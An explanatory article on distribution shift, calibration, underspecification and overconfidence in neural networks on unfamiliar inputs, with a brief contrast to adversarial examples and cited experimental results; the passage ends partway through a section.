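# Why neural networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and how this differs from adversarial examples

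## Training data, confidence scores and two kinds of failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. The network can be highly accurate on inputs that resemble those examples and still give wrong answers with high confidence scores on inputs that do not. Researchers call these unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD. Networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The two failures can look identical because both may produce a confident wrong answer. Whether they have the same cause depends on how a network learns and what its confidence score measures.

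### How a classifier learns, and what a test measures

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might sort photographs into cat, dog and horse. Its makers collect correctly labeled photographs and treat them as a sample from some source with a particular mixture of animals, cameras, lighting and backgrounds. The training distribution is that source, treated as a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. Nobody can write this distribution down, so the makers have only the sample.

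Training needs a number for how bad an answer is, and that number is the loss. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 100% costs nothing, 67% costs about 0.41, 9% costs about 2.41, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An optimisation procedure then changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, distinguish two versions of that average:

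population risk: R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

empirical risk: R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, ℓ is the loss, and X and Y are an input and its label from the training distribution. The makers care about the population risk, which is the average loss over everything that distribution could produce, but they can compute only the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n examples they have. Neither formula includes inputs from any other distribution.

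A large network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so the makers hold some labelled data back and measure accuracy on that. Because these held-out examples played no part in the fitting, they give a fair estimate of accuracy on the training distribution. The estimate can be quite precise, too: at 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images, sampling error is roughly 0.4 of a percentage point either way. But all of that precision concerns one source. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk on a new distribution Q as the risk on the training distribution P plus a remainder:

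risk on Q = risk on P + Δ

A held-out test set from P estimates the risk on P, and a larger one estimates it better. But no test set from P, whatever its size, can by itself limit Δ, the increase in risk when the data come from Q instead. That requires data from Q or an assumption about how Q relates to P.

### From raw scores to percentages

The last layer of a classifier network produces one raw score per class, positive or negative and of any size. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

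pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where z₁ to zₖ are the logits for k classes.

If a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the exponentials to 54.6, 7.39 and 1, which raises the probability of cat to about 87%. The classifier is now 20 points more confident, but the ranking is the same, so it gives the same answer and would score the same on any accuracy test.

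Adding a constant to every logit has no such effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (12, 11, 10) give exactly the same 67%, 24% and 9%, since the common factor cancels.

Engineers can stretch or shrink those gaps after training. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the example, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability for "cat" from 67% to about 51%, again without changing the answer.

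Adjusting the temperature cannot add an option for "none of these". The three probabilities must add up to one, so the largest is always at least a third, whatever the photograph shows. Zhao points out that softmax outputs are relative scores among the known classes and do not necessarily measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the classifier is right. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that of all the predictions made at 70% confidence, 30% should be wrong. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 70% was the correct figure.

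The common measure is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If the animal classifier is right 67% of the time on photographs with logits like (2, 1, 0), its confidence there is calibrated. The version with doubled logits makes the same mistakes at 87% confidence, so it is overconfident by 20 points, which an accuracy test would not detect.

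Ordinary training tends to push confidence upwards. Doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 when cat is the correct label, but raises it from 2.41 to 4.14 when horse is correct. Once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, larger logits reduce the loss on every example, so training can keep lowering the loss by scaling them up. Valdenegro-Toro gives this push towards 100% confidence as one reason why classifiers are miscalibrated.

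Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores can help identify mistakes. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its scores are the same for right and wrong answers.

### Shifted inputs and foreign ones

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Strictly, these terms describe where an input came from, which may not be clear from the input alone. A dim photograph of a dog, for example, could have come from the training source or from a night-time camera.

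In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting OOD inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter definition. A new distribution counts as OOD only if some region of inputs holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. By this definition, cars are OOD for an animal classifier. A clinic that differs from the training hospital only in seeing a higher proportion of sick patients would not qualify, although its distribution is different.

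The two most important kinds of change are covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) writes this as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the network never trained on, so none of its labels is right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with a deployed vision system. Running the system at night is an example of covariate shift, and its performance will probably drop even though the categories are familiar. Semantic shift occurs when the system encounters a bicycle but has no bicycle category.

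The two call for different behaviour. A classifier should still label a dog at night "dog", and the engineering problem is to make it do so reliably. There is no right label for the bicycle, so the best a classifier can do is decline to answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. It should reject the selfies, but a plain classifier will label each one as a dish.

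OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Near-OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples. Far-OOD inputs, such as images of digits or surface textures, differ in both content and low-level statistics and are easier to detect. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The benchmark groups OOD inputs for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them, because they could not be sorted by meaning, so the "far" label partly reflects how easy the inputs are to detect.

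Researchers use terms such as "OOD" and "covariate shift" differently, which matters when comparing results. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the correct label, but under the broad definition it is OOD. Valdenegro-Toro treats the arrival of new classes as covariate shift, while most detection researchers would call it semantic shift.

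### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err, without changing the input's correct label. For example, adding a faint pattern, computed to exploit a particular network, to a photograph of a cat can make that network classify it as a dog, even though any person would still see a cat.

Unfamiliar inputs can arise without an adversary, for example when night falls or a hospital buys a new scanner. They may also look nothing like the training data, whereas an adversarial example typically starts from a familiar image and stays very close to it. These differences do not prove that the problems are separate. Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples as an instance of covariate shift, which arguably fits the formal definition because the inputs change and the labels do not.

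### What a safe system would have to do

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists unfamiliar inputs as one of five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It lists deliberate attacks separately, under security. The paper considers a model that learns from one distribution and then runs on another, with few or no labels available from the new one. It says the model should often perform well on the new distribution and should also detect "when it is performing badly", ideally responding by acting cautiously or asking a person. In practice, the system must produce a signal that tracks whether its answers are wrong, without access to the correct ones.

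A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner, so it makes no confident mistakes on those images but is useless for classifying them.

*Concrete Problems* uses a fictional cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh products that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office. An office may also contain pets, and a robot with no experience of pets might try to wash them with soap. In both cases the robot can still clean, but it has no signal that the situation has changed. The paper's other example is a failure that several of its authors had seen in their own work. A speech recogniser trained on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech, yet is often highly confident in its errors.

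Confident errors are more dangerous because they are more likely to get past later safeguards. A doctor might review a wrong diagnosis made with 55% confidence, but probably not one made with 99%. Amodei and colleagues say that most machine learning systems rest on an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which good performance is assured only if the training and deployment distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds. They are nearly as wary of assuming covariate shift, a strong assumption that cannot be tested because checking whether the correct labels have stayed the same would require the labels.

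The speech example was an anecdote without numbers. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured the effect in a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They played it 400 sentences at 29 noise levels, and counted a token (a word or piece of a word) as overconfident if it was wrong with a softmax confidence of at least 0.7. Word errors began to climb steeply once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration held until the noise had roughly three to ten times the power of the speech. In heavy noise, 10 to 20% of all tokens were overconfident. The 2016 complaint therefore still applies to severe noise, but in moderate noise Whisper's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, which is much better than the 2016 paper described.

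Image classifiers have followed a similar course. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated, even without any shift. The average confidence of a ResNet, then a leading design, was well above its accuracy. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues corrupted test images with increasing severity, and calibration error rose with the corruption for every method they tried. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces these results. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current vision models move only slightly towards overconfidence on difficult shifted images, while older designs move much further. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes of scanner, region or population.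 Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, but methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data.

All of these measurements use inputs that have a correct label. Under semantic shift, no label is correct, so accuracy is zero by definition. Calibrated confidence would also have to be zero, which softmax cannot produce. At best, the cat, dog and horse classifier can be less confident on a bicycle than on a cat.

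## Why test accuracy does not settle behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A held-out test set does not measure Δ, the extra risk on a new distribution. This matters because high test accuracy is usually compatible with many different behaviours on unfamiliar inputs.

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so it constrains the network's function only at those inputs and, indirectly, at inputs that the network processes in a similar way. A large network can fit the examples with many different parameter settings, just as one equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions, so the function that training returns depends on more than the data. The architecture makes some functions easier to represent, the optimisation procedure reaches some before others, and the random seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The test examples come from the same source as the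 training examples, so functions that agree on all inputs from that source get the same test score, however much they differ on other inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model, not a neural network. In this model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early data, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less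 than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found equally good fits whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

### Shape and colour

Suppose a classifier must separate two kinds of object. Each object has a shape s and a colour c, and each of these is either +1 or −1. The correct label is the shape, but in the training data colour always agrees with shape. The classifier computes

f(s, c) = w_s·s + w_c·c

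and training pushes this output towards 2s. Because c equals s in training, the output is (w_s + w_c)·s, and any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. They also give identical outputs on every object in a test set from the same source. A million more test objects would not separate them.

If the colours are reversed, so that c = −s, the output becomes (w_s − w_c)·s. Training fixed the sum of the weights, but the output now depends on their difference.

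| Weights (w_s, w_c) | Output in training and test | Output with colour reversed | Result with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2s | 2s | always right |
| (1, 1) | 2s | 0 | no answer |
| (0, 2) | 2s | −2s | always wrong |

Training ends at the even compromise (1, 1) if both weights start at zero. Otherwise, the result depends on the small random difference between the starting weights. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the output and 2s. Gradient descent, the basic optimisation method for neural networks, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's feature. The two features are always equal in training, so both weights move by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays fixed. Starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) end at (1.2, 0.8), which gets every reversed object right. If the starting weights are swapped, training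 ends at (0.8, 1.2), which gets every reversed object wrong.

Real data are rarely so symmetrical. When a shortcut is more reliable in the training data than the genuine feature, training tends to favour the shortcut whatever the seed. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a case. As the agreement between colour and label rose to 98%, training accuracy approached 99%, while accuracy on data with that relationship reversed fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

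D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, because the best possible score on the training distribution requires the shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Models can also learn shortcuts that the best score doesn't require. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that gradient descent can lead even a linear classifier to rely on a spurious feature in tasks that look easy to learn properly. The paper traced this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that spurious correlations produce in the data.

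Retraining can help to distinguish structural failures from underspecified tasks. Models trained in the same way should fail in the same way if the failure is purely structural, but their behaviour should differ from one model to another if the task is underspecified.

### Three senses of "unpredictable"

A trained classifier is not normally random, since the same image produces the same scores each time. Calling its behaviour on OOD inputs unpredictable can mean three different things:

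- Its accuracy on a new distribution cannot be read off its test accuracy.
- Models with equal test accuracy disagree with one another on the new inputs.
- The model's own confidence gives no reliable warning that it is wrong.

The shape-and-colour classifiers show all three. If the output is the gap between two logits, an output of 2 means 88% confidence. With colour reversed, the colour-only classifier gets every answer wrong but is still 88% confident each time. The classifier with equal weights drops to 50%, which correctly indicates that its answers are unreliable. So whether confidence is informative can depend on which solution training happened to find.

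Test accuracy can predict how often a model will be wrong on a new distribution without predicting which inputs it will get wrong. For example, a group of models might all score 60% on the new distribution, as their test accuracy would suggest, but misclassify different images.

### Changing only the random seed

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same training data, differing only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

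The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from the usual source. Pairs of copies agreed on the label for 93.1% of these examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which shared words can be misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that answers "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first gets all of these subject-object swaps wrong. The copies' accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

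This supports two of the three senses. A copy's ordinary test score did not predict its accuracy on the swaps, and equally good copies behaved very differently. The experiment did not examine confidence. The effect was also narrower than the headline range suggests, because the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the second test's six main categories. The large spread came from the sixth, where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but in a different order, and the correct answer is "does not imply". Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copy did not handle word order well.

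BERT is tiny by current standards, but newer language models also generalise in unexpected ways of their own after fine-tuning. The problem also affects image classifiers. In the same kind of experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which shows many of the same classes of object in more varied settings.

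| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Pixelation made the spread in accuracy between models trained with different seeds more than 20 times as large. A model's ImageNet score did little to predict its rank on the corrupted images, since the correlations were weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The seed made little difference to accuracy when the brightness was altered, however, so its effect depends on the shift.

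The ObjectNet result is more surprising because accuracy hardly varied between models, yet two models gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with about 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because two models that are often wrong have more chances to be wrong in different ways. Still, the similar accuracy scores hid a lot of disagreement about individual images. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 versions of a larger network, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, which scored 86.2% on ImageNet. The increase in scale reduced disagreement, but two versions still differed on 25% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 9% of the matching ImageNet photographs.

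Their medical example was a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in their starting weights for the final stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera that had supplied no training images. They scored each copy on how well it ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. The scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test that allowed for the new camera's smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) gave p = 0.007.

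In the same experiment, D'Amour and colleagues compared the calibration of two of the ten copies. The two calibration curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but diverged markedly on the new one, where the same predicted probability of disease corresponded to different actual rates of disease depending on the copy. A hospital that checked calibration on its existing cameras would not have detected this difference.

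That is direct evidence that confidence can become unreliable under shift, but it comes from two models and one camera. Low confidence can still warn of errors under shift, as the results for Whisper in moderate noise show. A more general reason to distrust confidence is that the arithmetic many networks perform can make them extremely confident on inputs far from their training data.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that on familiar data the differences in accuracy between seeds are mostly noise from finite test sets. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test set in half. After full training, the network with the highest score on one half was no better than average on the other. Jordan also derived a way to estimate how much accuracy would vary between seeds if the test set were unlimited. For 1,000 networks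 trained on ImageNet, he estimated the standard deviation of this accuracy at 0.034 percentage points on the training distribution and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the same classes.

Almost all seeds are therefore equally good on familiar data, and even an enormous test set would show little difference between them. Real differences appear under shift, but they are modest here. Jordan estimates that 50 networks would typically include one pair more than a point apart on the sketches, whereas BERT's range was 66 points.

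### When accuracy elsewhere is predictable

Seed experiments compare models with almost the same test accuracy, but when models differ widely in quality, test accuracy can predict accuracy on shifted data very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a line.

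R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built by closely following the original procedure. It was 0.990 for CIFAR-10 models on images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for models on satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst-performing region. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but usually not off it.

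The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line also predicts a loss of accuracy. If it has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the origin, a model at 97.7% on familiar data would score 91.9% on the shifted data, and a model at 84.1% would score 75.8%, so the better model would stay ahead.

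Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical account of why this happens. In their model, two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that a given linear classifier uses, so the movement barely affects the classifier. The rescaling affects all classifiers by the same rule. The departure from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

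The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model, so the guarantee no longer applies if an adversary chooses the direction after inspecting the model. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a related case in a simple kind of network with random first-layer weights. A small shift aimed at one network's random weights tripled its error but hardly affected another network that was just as accurate on familiar data.

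Where the linear trend holds, test accuracy can be used to predict average accuracy on other data, but equally accurate models can still disagree on individual inputs. Miller and colleagues note that earlier research had also found linear trends on ObjectNet, the collection on which D'Amour's models gave different labels to half of the images. A model's test accuracy would therefore help to predict how many ObjectNet images it would get wrong, but not which ones.

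### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, in which models must detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, equivalent to guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with ordinary random noise (R² = 0.44). Their theory suggested that this was because the noise changes the pattern of correlations between pixels. When they added noise with the same correlations as the original images, R² rose to 0.93.

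A weak correlation between test accuracy and accuracy in a new setting makes test accuracy uninformative, but a negative one is worse, because choosing the model with the best test score then tends to select a poor one for that setting. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative correlation in Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of each of ten existing networks many times, with different seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals generally went with lower accuracy on the new one. The trend was faint with ordinary training and obvious with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. They also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets.

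Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse trend because of how they sampled models. If researchers train every model for the same long time, or keep only those with the best test scores, they see only a small part of the range of possible outcomes. To show this, they kept only those of their own models trained for ten passes and pooled them across the ten networks. The inverse trend disappeared, and the remaining models had similar test accuracy but different accuracy at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common inverse correlations are.

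In a larger 2025 study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data could hide a negative one in part of the new data. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on the whole fifth collection was +0.86. The researchers then searched the fifth collection for a subset on which the correlation would reverse, and found one of 55,000 images (about 77% of the collection) where it was −0.60. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the correlation was +0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images (about 16% of the total).

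A search for images that produce a negative correlation could find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed negative even when the two groups had different architectures, while random subsets of images kept the positive correlation. This makes chance an unlikely explanation. The reversal isn't just an effect of difficult images either, because the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. The search needs correct labels for the new data and many trained models, so it can reveal a hidden failure but doesn't help anyone predict it.

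The size of the effect varied greatly. In PACS, a collection of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clear reversal was 6% of the images. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. This claim is stronger than the measurements support. The percentages match the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, and a correlation of that size shows only a tendency for the ranking to reverse.

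The subsets also had much less effect on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify pictures without training on the specific task. Their correlations remained between +0.62 and +1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

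The line may also be partly due to the choice of benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line should disappear when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line. On this account, the usual benchmarks rarely include a shift like reversing the colours, so an upward line on one of them is weak evidence that a model has learned to use shape.

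Test accuracy is therefore most useful for predicting average accuracy under a mild shift, where the features that helped in training still help. Teney and colleagues expect such predictions to fail as shifts grow and more of those features become misleading, although they call this ordering informal and say that one cannot know in advance where a task will fall in it. Establishing the linear trend also requires labelled data from the new distribution and a varied set of models. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar shifts to follow a similar trend once one has appeared. A hospital that had found such a trend on several scanners could use it to choose a classifier for another scanner of the same kind, but it would still need labelled images from that scanner to find out whether the classifier was failing a particular group of patients.

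## What a network computes far from its training data

Test accuracy does not show what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, but the network's calculations limit the possibilities. In a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further and further in one direction. On realistic unfamiliar images and text, however, average predictions usually move towards a cautious default. These findings are compatible because they involve different ways of moving away from the training data.

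### Linear regions

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. A unit is active when its output is positive. As long as the same units stay active, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, because every step of the calculation is a weighted sum plus a constant, and chaining such steps gives another weighted sum plus a constant.

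The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a linear region. The regions have flat sides and are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions, and the outermost ones must extend to infinity.

For example, suppose a network with a single unit takes a number t as input, computes h = max(0, t), and outputs logits of 2h for cat and h + 1 for dog. When t is positive, the logits are 2t and t + 1. When t is negative, the unit is inactive and the logits stay at 0 and 1. These are the network's two regions, and both go on forever.

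A ReLU network continues in a straight line beyond its last boundary. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at the right-hand edge, so the network continues roughly along 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases. The straight line is correct if the true relationship is also made of straight pieces and the training data include every bend. For example, a ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x|, with the bend at zero in its data, extrapolates with almost no error.

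### Confidence along a ray

Straight-line growth in the logits can make a classifier highly confident far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for inputs of the form αx, where x is a fixed input and α is a growing multiplier. These inputs lie on a ray from the origin, the point where every input value is zero. If no two classes have identical slopes in any linear region, then for almost every x, the softmax probability of some class tends to 100% as α grows.

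The proof has two steps. The ray can enter each convex region only once and there are finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, every logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. One logit grows fastest, except in rare directions where two tie exactly, so its lead over every other logit increases without limit. Softmax depends exponentially on those leads:

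confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(cⱼ − α·gⱼ))

Here gⱼ is how much faster the leading logit grows than logit j, and cⱼ is a constant. Since every gⱼ is positive, every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

In the one-unit network, the cat logit leads by 2t − (t + 1) = t − 1. This table's last column shows the effect of a temperature of 10.

| Distance t | Logits | Confidence in cat | Confidence at temperature 10 |
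|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 88% | 55% |
| 6 | 12 and 7 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 51 | 102 and 52 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

This happens whether or not the input looks like a cat. Dividing the lead by a fixed temperature only postpones the problem, because the lead still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, since these answers have the highest confidence of all.

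In the one-unit network, the condition fails when t is negative. Both logits then have a slope of zero, so confidence in dog stays at 73% however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider it "hardly imaginable" that the condition would fail in all the outer regions of a normally trained network. A real network has many units with different weights, so some are likely to be active in any direction.

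### Classifiers that become less certain with distance

Confidence does not have to rise with distance. A radial-basis network scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where fₖ is the logit for class k, xₗ is a training example, aₖₗ is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from every example, all the exponentials approach zero, so all the logits do too. Softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

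Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With three classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of about 2.4 is enough to bring every probability within one percentage point of a third. The price is that the network gives up on all distant inputs, including any that it could have classified correctly.

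Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) takes a Bayesian approach, which keeps track of uncertainty about the weights instead of relying on a single trained setting. In a two-class problem, this uncertainty grows with distance at the same rate as the logit, so their ratio levels off and confidence stays below 100%. But confidence can still level off well above 50%, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out, so the approach only partly fixes overconfidence. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) came closer to the guarantee by combining a classifier with a second ReLU network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The combined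 system's confidence provably falls as inputs move away from the training data.

### Images cannot move away forever

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Brightening a photograph whose brightest pixel is already at 1 produces an invalid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images.

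The researchers tested how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the valid maximum of 1, so the researchers moved them back into range. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

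So valid images can also trigger the problem, but these are unusual because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values past the limit, and clipping then sets all of those to full brightness. The same CIFAR-10 network was less confident on unscaled images, with average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 82.5% on blurred noise and 80.0% on house numbers. The last two figures are far too high for images that contain none of the network's ten classes, but they are lower than its confidence on familiar images, and the theorem does not predict this difference.

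### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that this drop in confidence follows a general pattern. As high-dimensional inputs become less familiar, they proposed, a network's predictions approach the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

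If half of the animal classifier's training photographs show cats, 30% show dogs and 20% show horses, a classifier whose output cannot depend on the photograph does best by always outputting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. This gives an average loss of 1.03, whereas outputting one third for each class would give 1.10. With cross-entropy loss, the best constant output is always the mix of labels in the training data. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average of the training labels.

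This default is cautious only when the labels are reasonably balanced. If 95% of a hospital's training scans are healthy, a network that reverts completely to the default on an unfamiliar scan will predict "healthy" with 95% confidence, whatever the scan shows.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, including corrupted photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from patients in other countries and Amazon reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its examples from the training examples. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier assigns to the correct source for the test examples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two sets, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

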